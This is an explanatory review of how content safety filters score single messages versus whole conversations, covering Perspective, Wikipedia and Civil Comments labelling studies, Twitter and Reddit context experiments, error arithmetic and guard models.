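# Classifying single messages or whole conversations in content safety filters

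## How a filter scores one comment, and what it leaves out

A content safety filter is a program that estimates whether a piece of text is harmful, so that a website or chatbot can block it, hide it or send it to a person for review. News sites run these filters on readers' comments, and chatbot companies run them on what users type and what the chatbot answers. Many of the earlier filters are toxicity detectors, classifiers that assign each comment a number between 0 and 1. The standard one for most of the past decade has been Perspective, a free service that Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017.

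Perspective uses isolated scoring, which judges each message from its own text alone. A person reading a reply, by contrast, has usually seen the comment it answers, and may know the writer or notice that the offensive words are a quotation. The target comment is the one the filter has to judge, and the parent comment is the one the target replies to. Context includes the parent and anything else outside the target's own words that bears on its meaning. The opposite extreme from isolated scoring is conversation-level classification, which gives one judgement to a whole conversation, or to all of it so far.

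### From votes to a decision

*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) describes a search for personal attacks among 63 million comments on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. The researchers paid crowd workers to label about 116,000 of the comments, then trained a classifier to imitate the workers on the rest. At least ten workers judged each labelled comment, without seeing the discussion around it.

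If seven out of ten workers call a comment an attack, a majority vote labels it an attack, while a fractional label of 0.7 keeps the disagreement. Wulczyn and colleagues tried both and found that training on fractions gave the better classifier, even at predicting what the majority would decide. The classifier learns which short runs of characters tend to go with attacks, an approach that copes well with misspelled swear words. It scores a new comment by predicting the share of raters who would call it an attack. Wulczyn and colleagues set a threshold of 0.425 and counted every comment that scored above it as an attack.

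Toxicity is a broader target than personal attack. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, define it as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation. Jigsaw uses nearly the same wording in *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, and Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, apply the definition to their own Wikipedia data. The largest public collection, Civil Comments, is also based on it and holds nearly two million comments from a news-comment platform that closed in 2017. Raters chose between very toxic, toxic, hard to say and not toxic, and the label is the share who picked one of the toxic answers. Roughly 8% of the comments are classed as toxic. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments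 dataset* (2023) gives ten raters per comment and over a hundred for some, but Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found only four for most of the comments in the reply threads.

The definition depends on whether a comment would drive people out of a discussion, but the raters never saw the discussion. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out another inconsistency. The published definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave, while the raters' instructions accepted either.

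A model that sees only words also learns which words happen to accompany the label. Borkan and colleagues describe toxicity models that associate terms such as "gay" and "muslim" with toxicity because abusers use them so often. Newer models make other mistakes. Yue asked Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, the Civil Comments question and counted its mistakes on comments that the crowd had called non-toxic. Haiku flagged 12% of the comments without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups.

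Sources disagree about what a Perspective score of 0.8 means. A GitHub user quotes a passage from Perspective's documentation saying that eight in ten people would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject that reading. They write that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set that was half toxic and half non-toxic, so the score reflects the model's confidence under a balance that no real comment section has. The meaning also depends on the training label, because a model trained on majority votes predicts the chance that most raters object rather than the share who object.

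Someone has to decide how to act on the score. Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, left that to publishers, who could queue high-scoring comments for moderators, warn the writer, or let readers sort by toxicity. The Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, an add-on for a comment system, rejects comments that score above 0.8 unless the site changes the setting. Researchers often used 0.7, and according to Hartmann and colleagues, many never reported their threshold.

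### Counting the errors

Wulczyn and colleagues published enough figures to show what a threshold does. In their random sample 0.9% of comments were attacks. Applied to 100,000 such comments, their error rates give these counts:

| Raters' majority label | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 567 | 333 | 900 |
| Not an attack | 337 | 98,763 | 99,100 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter flags, here 567 of 900, or 63%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 337 of 99,100, or 0.34%. Because harmless comments are so numerous, even this low rate means that 337 of the 904 flagged comments, more than a third, are harmless. Overall accuracy would be a poor guide, since the filter gets 99.3% of these comments right and a filter that flagged nothing would still get 99.1%.

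Raising the threshold lowers both the false-positive rate and recall. Researchers can compare classifiers without fixing a threshold by using AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The best Wikipedia classifier reached 0.966, on a test set that contained many more attacks than ordinary talk pages do. A filter can rank comments very well and still miss a third of the attacks at the threshold its makers chose.

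Rarity is a bigger problem in chatbot traffic. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that 0.04% of a sample of prompts sent by users to OpenAI's models involved self-harm. In 100,000 such prompts, a filter with the same recall and false-positive rate as the Wikipedia classifier would catch about 25 of the 40 harmful ones and also flag about 340 harmless ones.

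All of these measures treat the raters' labels as correct. If raters misjudged a comment because they couldn't see what it was replying to, a filter that makes the same mistake scores better on that comment than one that reads the thread and judges it correctly.

### Why raters saw the comment alone

Cost is a large part of the reason filters leave out context. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, call context expensive and slow to collect on crowdsourcing platforms because it is hard to ensure that raters consider it. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed workers several earlier comments, the workers tended to ignore all of them. The researchers then showed only the parent comment and the discussion title, and asked whether the parent was more, less or equally toxic, so that workers had to read it.

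Pavlopoulos and colleagues examined ten public datasets and found none that included the text of both the target comment and its parent, with a usable link between the two. Several of the datasets consisted of tweets, and platforms often delete abusive tweets.

Wulczyn and colleagues deliberately left the author's past behaviour and the surrounding discussion out of their model so that anyone could test it by typing in a sentence, and so that it would work outside Wikipedia. Speed was another advantage of text-only models, and Perspective answered in about a tenth of a second. Perspective's designers planned to add context. Google's software library for the service defines a field for the article or earlier comment that the scored comment responds to, and a copy of the documentation at Modsys marks the feature as "coming soon". In the service's last year, Hartmann and colleagues still described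 it as a tool that scores isolated text.

### Three functions

To distinguish the alternatives, let a conversation $C$ consist of messages $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$, and let $x_t$ be the target message.

- $f(x_t)$ scores the target from its own text. This is isolated scoring.
- $f(x_1, \dots, x_t)$ also scores the target, but after reading everything that came before it.
- $F(C)$ gives one score to the conversation as a whole.

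Xenos and colleagues give an example in which the first two differ. Someone asks for the title of "that 'hell out' movie", and someone else replies "Keep the hell out". On its own, the reply looks hostile, so $f(x_2)$ is high. After the question, it is a film title, so $f(x_1, x_2)$ should be low. Suppose the first person then writes that only an idiot would sit through a film like that, and the second answers that it was on late and there was nothing else to watch. That fourth message is harmless with or without the thread, so both versions of $f$ are low for it, but $F(C)$ may well be high because the conversation contains an insult.

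The right score depends on the decision. A moderator needs $f$ to decide whether to delete the fourth message and $F$ to decide whether the thread needs attention. Using the highest isolated score in the thread as $F$ would not work, because it would flag this conversation at the film title, before anyone had been rude, and would never find harm that appears only when messages are read together.

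In a live chat, a filter can recompute $F$ on the conversation so far after every turn, which gives it the same input as $f(x_1, \dots, x_t)$. However, $f(x_1, \dots, x_t)$ indicates whether the newest message is harmful given the others, while $F$ indicates whether the conversation has become harmful at any point.

### What counts as context

Researchers have studied preceding turns more than any other kind of context. Pavlopoulos and colleagues quote a Wikipedia editor who writes "Great argument!" beneath a comment calling somebody "inherently stupid". The reply may be sarcastic or may applaud the insult, and a reader needs the parent comment even to guess which. Earlier turns also carry statistical information. Wulczyn and colleagues found that 15.6% of the comments immediately before and after an attack on a page were also attacks, compared with 0.7% of those next to harmless comments.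 This is a reason to be more suspicious of a comment in a heated thread, but it is weaker than a reason to interpret the comment differently. The film title was innocent because of what it meant, whatever the mood of the forum. In the Wikipedia sample of Pavlopoulos and colleagues, the parent changed the human label for about one comment in twenty.

Quotation marks can show that a comment repeats someone else's words, but the comment usually doesn't show who first said them or why the writer is repeating them. Wulczyn and colleagues let their raters mark attacks as "being reported or quoted" but did not use the answers. Markov and colleagues did include the distinction in their labelling rules, which do not count hateful words as undesired content when someone quotes them in order to comment on them.

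A message's purpose and setting also matter. Xenos and colleagues observe that an actor in a play about a murder may speak lines that would be illegal elsewhere. Markov and colleagues label "I will kill you" as violence but concede that the same sentence may be unobjectionable in fiction. Who is speaking matters too. Hartmann and colleagues cite several studies in which Perspective over-flagged slurs that members of the insulted group had reclaimed.

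None of the three functions uses history across sessions, because even $F(C)$ takes only $C$ as input. Wulczyn and colleagues counted 34 users on Wikipedia in 2015 who each made more than 20 attacks and together produced almost 9% of all attacks. Even a filter that read every thread in full would need a record of authors to connect these users' attacks across threads. For a chatbot, the equivalent history is what the same user asked in earlier conversations.

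### From Perspective to guard models

At its peak Perspective processed 500 million requests a day, and its clients included the New York Times and Vox Media. In 2022 Lees, Sorensen and colleagues described a new model for the service in *A New Generation of Perspective API*. It was a single multilingual network, trained on 38 million records labelled by people, and it still took one text and returned a toxicity value. By then researchers were also using Perspective to remove toxic text from language models' training data and to score the models' output. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. The service is now in its last weeks. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective closed to new users in February 2026 and will run until December 31, 2026, and the company will not help existing users move to another service. Jigsaw says it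 is closing Perspective because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that later work can still be compared with a decade of results.

The successors were developed around chatbots. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which Markov and colleagues describe, expanded the categories from toxicity to sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and was trained partly on the company's own traffic. In 2023, Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta criticized existing moderation tools in *Llama Guard* for enforcing a fixed policy, running on small models, and not separating the risk in what a user asks from the risk in what an assistant answers. Their replacement is a guard model, a language model trained or prompted to label prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. It receives a list of forbidden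 categories, a conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's. It returns "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the categories violated. An operator can change the policy by rewriting the list, without training a new classifier. Because the input can include a conversation, a guard model can in principle compute any of the three functions, though models differ in how much of the conversation they read.

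## How often the preceding comment changes a human label

A filter that scores comments one at a time makes avoidable mistakes only if the rest of the thread would change a comment's label. Researchers measure how often that happens by collecting two labels for each comment, one from people who see it alone and one from people who also see what came before. A comment is context-sensitive if its two labels differ. But two groups who read the same text also disagree, so an experiment has to separate that disagreement from the effect of context.

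### 250 Wikipedia comments

Pavlopoulos and colleagues drew 250 random replies from Wikipedia's talk pages. One group of crowd workers saw only the reply, and another group also saw the parent comment and the discussion title. No worker could be in both groups, so nobody judged a reply alone after having read its parent. Three workers in each group judged each reply, and the researchers averaged each group's three votes and rounded the result to toxic or not toxic.

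The label changed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. Raters labeled nine of them toxic only when they saw the parent comment, and the other four stopped being labeled toxic. In one comment that seemed less toxic in context, an editor asks whether an icon might be read as "Burn a gay". The parent comment shows that the editors are discussing a flame drawn over a gay pride emblem. Raters found the phrase "Pigs Are People Too" toxic only when they saw that it answered a question about a lesbian user.

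The 5.2% rate understates how much context matters for toxic comments, because most of the 250 comments were harmless with or without it. Raters called 11 comments toxic when they saw them alone and 16 when they also saw the parent. Four of the 11 lost the label when raters saw the parent, and nine other comments gained it. If the in-context labels were the standard, a filter that matched the raters who saw comments alone would have a recall of 44% (seven of 16), and four of its 11 flags would be mistakes.

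### How much of this is disagreement between raters

Two panels of three people can reach different majorities even when they read the same text. If each rater has a probability $q$ of calling a particular comment toxic, a majority of three does so with probability $m = 3q^2 - 2q^3$, and two independent panels disagree with probability $2m(1-m)$. This probability is about 5% for a comment that one rater in ten would call toxic and 50% for a comment that divides raters evenly.

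Applying this to the 250 comments requires the rate at which single raters disagree with the majority, which Yue reports for Civil Comments. There, a single rater flags 59.5% of the comments that the other raters' majority calls toxic and 6.5% of those that it doesn't. If the Wikipedia workers disagreed with the majority at the same rates and about 14 of the 250 comments were really toxic, two panels that saw identical text would disagree on about 12 comments, nearly as many as the 13 whose labels changed.

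The Wikipedia workers were probably more consistent than that. Pavlopoulos and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.7 on a small part of a larger dataset. Alpha measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. When about 5% of votes are toxic, two raters would disagree on about 10% of comments by chance, so an alpha of 0.7 means they disagree on about 3%. The majority votes of two groups of three raters disagree no more often than two single raters do. On this estimate, noise would account for at most seven or eight of the 13 changes.

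The nine-to-four split is also weak evidence. If noise raised and lowered labels equally often, at least nine of 13 changes would be upward 13% of the time. Pavlopoulos and colleagues report a significant rise in toxicity (P < .01), but the changed labels alone don't justify that much confidence.

The larger dataset makes the rise much more convincing. Workers judged 10,000 random comments alone and another 10,000 with the parent comment and discussion title. They called 59 comments toxic in the first set and 151 in the second, a difference far too big to be chance. Because the two sets contain different comments, nobody can count how many labels context changed. But if the same rates held for one set of comments judged both ways, with 0.6% toxic alone and 1.5% toxic in context, at most about 2.1% of labels could differ. That is less than half of the 5.2% in the small experiment, which relied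 on only 19 workers with context and 23 without. A few strict workers may have raised its toxicity rates.

The share of toxic comments that raters miss when they don't see the parent comment is more consistent across the two experiments. At most 59 of the 151 toxic comments could also have looked toxic alone, so at least 92, or 61%, would not have. In the small experiment, the share was 56%. On Wikipedia, then, seeing the parent comment changes very few labels overall but a large share of the toxic ones.

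### 10,000 news comments

Xenos and colleagues took 10,000 random comments from Civil Comments, which already had labels from people who had seen each comment alone. They hired five new raters per comment and showed them the parent as well. For each comment $p$ they computed

$$\delta(p) = s^{oc}(p) - s^{ic}(p)$$

where $s^{oc}$ is the share of out-of-context raters who called the comment toxic and $s^{ic}$ is the share of in-context raters who did. A positive δ means that the comment looked less toxic to the people who saw its parent. One reply accuses another reader of "innate bigotry and racism". Of the people who saw it alone, 70% called it toxic. Nobody did after seeing the parent, which complained that foreigners had ruined their own country's environment and were coming to do the same again. Its δ is +0.7.

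With context, the toxicity score stayed the same for 66.1% of the comments, rose for 9.6% and fell for 24.3%. When the researchers reduced each score to toxic or not toxic, 5.3% of the labels changed. That is nearly the same percentage as in the small Wikipedia experiment, but the changes were mostly in the opposite direction.

The share of scores that changed, 33.9%, overstates the effect of the parent comment. Most Civil Comments posts have four original raters, and four votes can only give a score of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, while five votes give multiples of 20%. The two scores can match only if both panels are unanimous, so one dissenting vote on either panel produces a nonzero δ. At the 6.5% error rate that Yue measured, four independent raters would leave at least one toxic vote on 24% of harmless comments, so many of the downward changes may come from the absence of a single toxic vote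 in the second panel.

Noise of this kind can't explain why so many more scores fell than rose. When Yue went back to 9,903 of these comments, the original raters had called 7.2% of them toxic and the raters who saw the parent called only 1.2% toxic. At least five in six of the original toxic labels therefore disappeared. (These figures imply slightly more changes than the 5.3% of Xenos and colleagues, probably because Yue counts an even split as toxic.)

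It is less clear that the parent comment was responsible. The original crowd scored the comments out of context, and Xenos and colleagues later recruited another crowd to score them in context, so δ also includes any difference between the two crowds. Such differences can be substantial. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), annotators from outside the targeted group rated content targeting Asians as less toxic than members did, and content targeting Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. Isolating the parent comment's effect would have required the new crowd to judge the comments alone as well.

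### Tweets that one crowd judged twice

Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, used the same pool of workers to label tweets with and without the earlier tweets in the thread. They started from a public collection of about 100,000 tweets and kept the 8,018 that were still online and had at least one earlier tweet in the thread. Three workers judged each tweet after seeing all the earlier tweets that the researchers could recover. About three months later, workers judged the tweets alone. Workers labelled 1,472 tweets (18%) abusive when they saw them alone and 800 (10%) when they saw the thread.

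*Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) is a second analysis of these labels, although it gives the two rounds in the opposite order. It counts 1,070 tweets whose label changed, 81% of them from abusive to not abusive. Together with the totals, that count is enough to fill in the same table for the tweets as for the 250 Wikipedia comments:

| Toxic or abusive label | Wikipedia comments | Tweets |
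|---|---|---|
| Alone and in context | 7 | 601 |
| Only alone | 4 | 871 |
| Only in context | 9 | 199 |
| Neither | 230 | 6,347 |
| Total | 250 | 8,018 |

On Twitter, people who saw only the tweet flagged 75% of the tweets that people who had seen the thread labeled abusive, a much higher recall than on Wikipedia. But 59% of the tweets they flagged did not look abusive to people who had seen the thread.

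Rater noise is large here too. Workers agreed on 85.6% of labels in the round with context, so two panels could easily disagree on hundreds of tweets. But noise should push labels equally in both directions. Even if all 199 changes towards abuse were noise, along with 199 of the changes away from it, 672 changes would remain, or 63% of the total. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* reports a similar share from one author's manual check of changed labels, which attributed 55% to context, 31% to rater error and 14% to arbitrary choice. If the 55% holds for all 1,070 changes, context changed the label of about 7% of the tweets.

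Much of the fall has to do with swearing. Menini and colleagues found that the correlation between the presence of a swear word and the abusive label was 0.77 when workers saw tweets alone and 0.39 when they saw the thread. In one exchange, a user jokes about making a foul-mouthed phone call over an unanswered email, and a second user plays along with "I'm fucking hanging up now," which looks aggressive without the first tweet.

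The surviving tweets may exaggerate this pattern. The researchers could retrieve only 38% of the tweets originally labelled abusive or hateful, compared with 55% of the rest, because users had deleted tweets and Twitter had suspended accounts. If the worst tweets were more likely to disappear, friendly swearing would make up a larger share of the remaining tweets.

### Why the studies disagree about direction

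The Wikipedia raters found more toxicity when they saw the context, while the raters of news comments and tweets found less. Xenos and colleagues obscure this disagreement by calling their result consistent with the Wikipedia study, in which, they write, raters perceived fewer comments as toxic when they saw the parent. In the Wikipedia study, the share of comments rated toxic actually rose in both datasets, from 4.4% to 6.4% and from 0.6% to 1.5%. Four of that study's five authors also co-wrote the Xenos paper, whose related-work section correctly says that context can raise or lower perceived toxicity. Menini and colleagues noticed that the Wikipedia result was the opposite of theirs, and *Graphically Speaking* (2025), a later paper on detecting abuse, also contrasts the two results.

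Part of the contrast comes from how many comments looked toxic without context. Only 11 of the 250 Wikipedia comments did, so 11 labels could fall and 239 could rise. Among the tweets, 1,472 labels could fall. Context turned similar shares of harmless-looking messages toxic, 3.8% on Wikipedia and 3.0% on Twitter. It turned 36% of toxic-looking messages harmless on Wikipedia and 59% on Twitter, although the Wikipedia figure rests on only 11 comments. At the Wikipedia rates, about 535 tweets would have lost the abusive label and about 247 would have gained it, so context would still have lowered the total on Twitter.

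This makes the choice of sample important. A random sample of an ordinary forum contains few toxic-looking comments, so few labels can fall. Searching for hateful keywords finds many more. Yue used one such collection from the social network Gab, in which 43% of posts were hate speech. Keyword searches also find comments whose bad words might be innocent in context. Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict δ and used it to choose 250 comments from the rest of Civil Comments. New raters judged these and 250 random comments with the parent in view. The researchers counted a comment as context-sensitive if its δ was larger than the combined standard errors of the two groups of raters. This test classed 39.6% of the chosen comments as context-sensitive, compared with 17.2% of the random ones.

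At the Wikipedia rates, the share of news comments labeled toxic would have risen slightly from its initial 7.2%. It fell to 1.2% instead, so the starting mix of toxic and non-toxic comments doesn't explain the change. The most likely reason is that the annotators changed, though angry replies may also look more reasonable next to whatever provoked them.

The parent comment usually reveals different things on different platforms. Menini and colleagues cite earlier research in which people swore at friends to show familiarity, and a thread can make that friendliness clear. On Wikipedia's talk pages, the parent comment more often revealed that a bland sentence was sarcastic or aimed at someone.

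The instructions may also have affected the Wikipedia results. Pavlopoulos and colleagues made workers read the parent comment by asking whether it was more toxic than the comment they were labelling, less toxic or equally toxic. Without such a check, workers who ignore the context make its effect look smaller than it is. But the question may also make raters think about toxicity, and only the workers who saw the context had to answer it. In pilot tests for *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, Madhyastha, Founta and Specia (2023) noticed that workers who could see the follow-up questions in advance seemed inclined to call more content toxic. The researchers therefore hid those questions until a worker had given a verdict.

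Madhyastha and colleagues' main experiment used 1,500 Reddit comments that moderators had removed, and separate groups of workers judged them with and without context. Each comment had six or nine workers per condition, three from each demographic group being compared. Like the Wikipedia study, this one found more toxicity with context. In the part that compared men and women, context increased the number of comments that a majority of women called toxic and left the number for men about the same. Context made no difference when only the votes that workers were confident about were counted. Workers called about half of the comments in that part toxic, so context could have lowered the number as well as raised it. But the context was only the title and image of the original post, not earlier comments, and workers were asked to judge the title, image and comment together. An offensive image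 could therefore make a harmless comment count as toxic, which is a different effect from a parent comment changing what a reply means.

### Counter-speech and longer threads

A choice between toxic and not toxic hides some of what the parent reveals. *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (2022) uses three labels: hate, counter-hate, which means challenging or condemning someone else's hate, and neutral. Crowd workers labelled 6,846 Reddit replies with the parent in view and then, in a second phase, without it. The table shows what happened to the labels that workers had given with the parent:

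| Label with the parent | Hate without it | Counter-hate without it | Neutral without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 57.4% | 8.4% | 34.2% |
| Counter-hate | 18.7% | 26.2% | 55.1% |
| Neutral | 9.7% | 8.1% | 82.2% |

Without the parent comment, workers missed 43% of the hateful replies. They also called nearly a fifth of the counter-hate hateful, so a filter trained on these labels would learn to flag some of the people who object to abuse. Some of the label changes are probably noise, since 18% of neutral replies also changed label. But workers recognized only about a quarter of the counter-hate without the parent, and they probably could not have done much better because they could not see what the replies objected to.

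All these comparisons except the one on Twitter showed raters at most one earlier comment. In the Twitter study, Menini and colleagues found that raters shown the context labeled 12% of tweets abusive after one earlier tweet, 10% after two to five and 6% after six or more. Tweets from longer threads were also labeled abusive less often when shown alone, at 20%, 18% and 14%, so part of the trend comes from the kind of conversation that runs long. But context also lowered the rate by a larger proportion in longer threads, by 42% after one earlier tweet and 56% after six or more. This fits the idea that further context keeps clearing up misunderstandings, but the researchers didn't vary the length for any given tweet. A direct test would show raters the same tweet with one earlier message and then with the whole thread.

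More recent work has started to show annotators longer stretches of conversation. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic reasoning in context, three fluent speakers of each language judge every comment while seeing a whole sub-thread with that comment highlighted. They also mark the words, in the comment or its context, that identify the subject of the toxicity. Annotators who have to mark words in the thread are less likely to skip it, which was the problem that led Pavlopoulos and colleagues to show only one earlier comment.

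## Whether classifiers improve when shown the preceding comment

Seeing the parent comment changes the human label of about one comment in twenty, and on Wikipedia more than half of the toxic labels appear only when raters see it. A classifier that receives the parent should recover some of those labels. Researchers usually test this by comparing versions of a classifier with and without the parent on the same comments. Most of these tests have found little or no improvement. Some were too small to detect one, and others used comments whose labels seldom depended on the parent.

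### Ways to feed in a parent comment

The simplest way to show a classifier the preceding comment is to join it to the target comment and score the combined text. This works with any existing classifier, including Perspective, which outsiders cannot retrain. But nothing in the combined text marks which words the classifier should judge, so a polite reply to an insult can get a high score because of the insult.

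A special symbol called a separator token marks the boundary between the two texts. Many of these experiments use BERT, a Google language model that was originally trained on pairs of passages divided in this way. Further training on labelled pairs of comments can then teach it to apply the label to the second text.

Another option is a second encoder. One network turns the target into a list of numbers, another does the same for the parent, and a final layer classifies the target using both lists. Pavlopoulos and colleagues used BERT for the target. For the parent, they used a smaller recurrent network, which processes text word by word, because two copies of BERT did not fit in their graphics card's memory.

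In longer threads, a classifier may also need to know who is answering whom. In *Putting Context in Context*, Penzo, Longa and colleagues (2024) wrote this structure into the text by starting each comment with a phrase such as "1st user" and the time since the discussion began. The numbering restarts in every discussion, so the classifier cannot build a profile of someone across threads.

The best way to add context depends on the classifier. When Menini and colleagues gave classifiers the earlier tweets in a thread, BERT did better with the context and the target tweet kept separate, while a recurrent network did better with them merged into one text.

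### The 2020 experiment

Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried joined text, a separator token and a second encoder as ways to show classifiers the parent comment. Raters had judged 10,000 of their 20,000 Wikipedia comments alone and the other 10,000 with the parent. The team trained some classifiers on the first set and others on the second, and always tested on comments from the second. The first three rows of this table show classifiers trained on the second set. The last two show classifiers trained on much larger collections of comments without parents.

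| Classifier | How the parent enters | AUC without parent | AUC with parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | Second encoder | 0.564 | 0.580 |
| BERT | Second encoder | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| BERT | Separator token | 0.735 | 0.735 |
| BERT trained on 100,000 news comments | Joined text | 0.781 | 0.817 |
| Perspective | Joined text | 0.793 | 0.819 |

When the training labels came from raters who had seen comments alone, adding the parent comment lowered the AUC in all three comparisons. The gains in the last two rows were larger, but neither was statistically significant. Pavlopoulos and colleagues reported finding no evidence that context improves toxicity classifiers.

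The test could easily have missed a real improvement. Each test split held 2,000 comments, of which about 30 were toxic. Moving one of those 30 from the bottom of the ranking to the top adds about one thirtieth, or 0.033, to the AUC, which is more than Perspective's whole gain of 0.026. By a standard formula, the standard error of an AUC near 0.8 is about 0.05 on a split of this size. The researchers averaged results over five random splits, which helps, but all five drew on the same 151 toxic comments.

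Training data were just as scarce, with about 90 toxic comments in a training split with in-context labels and about 35 in one with out-of-context labels. The recurrent network barely beat chance, so it had hardly learned to recognise toxicity in the target comment, let alone how a parent comment changes it.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues offer a different explanation: context-sensitive comments are so rare that getting them wrong hardly affects the test results. That is true of accuracy but not of AUC, which weights every toxic comment equally. At least 61% of the toxic comments in this dataset, or about 18 of the 30 in each split, would probably not have looked toxic without the parent comment. A classifier that used the parent well therefore had plenty of room to improve, but it had only about 55 such comments to learn from.

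Joining a reply to its parent comment may improve results because personal attacks on Wikipedia tend to occur next to other attacks, not because the classifier reads the reply better. Adding a hostile parent's words raises the reply's score. Since replies to hostile comments are more likely than average to be toxic, this improves the overall ranking, but it also raises the scores of polite replies to insults.

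### How much accuracy could rise

Suppose that a share $s$ of comments is context-sensitive and that the parent lets the classifier correct a share $c$ of them. Suppose also that the extra text causes new mistakes on a share $e$ of the remaining comments. If the classifier was previously wrong about all the context-sensitive comments and right about all the others, its accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = sc - (1-s)e.$$

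With $s = 5\%$, $c = 50\%$ and no new mistakes, accuracy rises by 2.5 percentage points. This is the maximum gain, because a real classifier already gets some context-sensitive comments right by luck and misclassifies some others when the input is longer. New mistakes on only 2.6% of the comments that aren't context-sensitive would cancel the gain.

A small change in accuracy can matter a great deal to a moderator. In the 250-comment Wikipedia experiment, a filter that gave the same labels as the raters who saw each comment alone would miss nine toxic comments and flag four harmless ones. If seeing the parent comment corrected half of each kind of error, accuracy would rise by only 2.6 points, but recall would rise from 44% to about 72% and mistaken flags would fall from four to two.

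### Testing on the comments that need context

Xenos and colleagues ran Perspective on their news comments twice, once on the target comment alone and once with the parent comment joined to it. They measured the mean absolute error, the average gap between Perspective's score and the share of in-context raters who called the comment toxic. Adding the parent made no visible difference over the whole dataset. The benefit should be largest for comments whose in-context and out-of-context human scores differed by at least 0.2, and for these the error was clearly smaller with the parent.

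Both versions of Perspective did worse as context sensitivity increased. Perspective was trained on ratings from people who judged comments alone, so its errors were largest where those ratings differed most from the ratings of people who also saw the parent comment. Xenos and colleagues concluded that detectors need training data with many more context-sensitive comments.

Perspective's error may have shrunk because adding the parent lowered its scores, without the model using the parent to interpret the reply. Most context-sensitive comments in this dataset looked less toxic in context, so anything that lowered the scores would have brought them closer to the in-context labels. Parents averaged 69 words and targets 57, so joining the two dilutes a rude reply with text that is usually harmless. Replacing the real parent with an unrelated comment of the same length would show how much of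 the gain comes from dilution. Xenos and colleagues tested artificial parents, but report only that the error still rose with context sensitivity.

If only a minority of comments need context, a filter could fetch the parent for those and score the rest alone. Xenos and colleagues therefore trained models to predict δ, the drop in a comment's toxicity score when raters see its parent. The best model, based on BERT, distinguished context-sensitive comments from the rest with an AUC of 0.805. Three simpler models based on word frequencies reached between 0.597 and 0.717. All four models used only the target comment. Adding the parent did not improve predictions in preliminary tests, perhaps because readers can tell from a reply like "NO!!" alone that it depends on an earlier comment.

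For that AUC, a comment counts as context-sensitive only if raters found it clearly less toxic when they saw the parent. This can happen only if some raters found the comment toxic without the parent, so a model can do well by recognising comments that look rude. The AUC does not measure whether a model can spot the comments that isolated scoring misses, which look harmless alone but are toxic in context, such as "Great argument!" beneath an insult.

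The predictor is more convincing as a way to collect training data. The 250 comments it ranked highest, out of nearly two million, were context-sensitive more than twice as often as random ones, although most still were not. Raters also said more often that the parent comment had helped them. Xenos and colleagues then added 5,000 comments to the predictor's training data in five rounds, using its own predictions as labels. This reduced its error, and the reduction was larger when the predictor selected the comments than when they were picked at random.

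### Why other experiments disagree

Later studies mostly report F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful. F1 is high only when recall and precision are both high. Researchers often calculate F1 separately for harmful and harmless items, then average the two scores.

Menini and colleagues found that BERT reached an F1 of 89.3% on single tweets but only about 76% when it also received the earlier tweets. The gap remained when they gave both versions the same numbers of abusive and harmless examples. However, the two versions also had different labels to predict, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the extra input. The single-tweet labels were easier to learn than the thread labels because they closely followed the presence of swear words.

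Penzo and colleagues made the missing comparison on the same collection of tweets, using the same labels for both inputs. F1 was 80.7% with the target tweet alone and 81.4% with the whole thread, but the difference was not significant.

Conversations with chatbots gave a similar result. *ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) contains 6,837 user messages to three conversational systems, labelled by annotators who saw the preceding turns. BERT's F1 was 88.9% on the user's message alone, 89.0% with the system's previous turn added, and 88.2% with three earlier turns. A simpler classifier based on word frequencies fell from 84.4% on the message alone to 74.5% with three earlier turns. It received all the turns as one bag of words, so it could not distinguish an insult in the latest message from one two turns earlier.

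Context probably added so little for BERT because of the kind of abuse in *ConvAbuse*. Users aimed 92% of the abuse at the system itself, and only 16% of the abuse was implicit. An explicit insult to a chatbot is usually clear without the previous turn.

Context helps more on data where the label often depends on an earlier message. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), researchers asked people to write offensive messages that a classifier would mistake for safe ones, then retrained the classifier on the messages that had fooled it. Within a dialogue, these messages contained less profanity and relied more on figurative language, negation and knowledge of the world. According to Cercas Curry and colleagues, the test used five earlier turns. Context improved performance when the classifier's architecture took it into account. Because the writers were trying to defeat a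 filter, their messages show how much context can help in difficult cases, but not how often ordinary users write such messages.

The Reddit replies in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* are closer to ordinary use. Their labels also often depended on the parent comment, and according to Penzo and colleagues, adding that comment improved classifiers on this task too.

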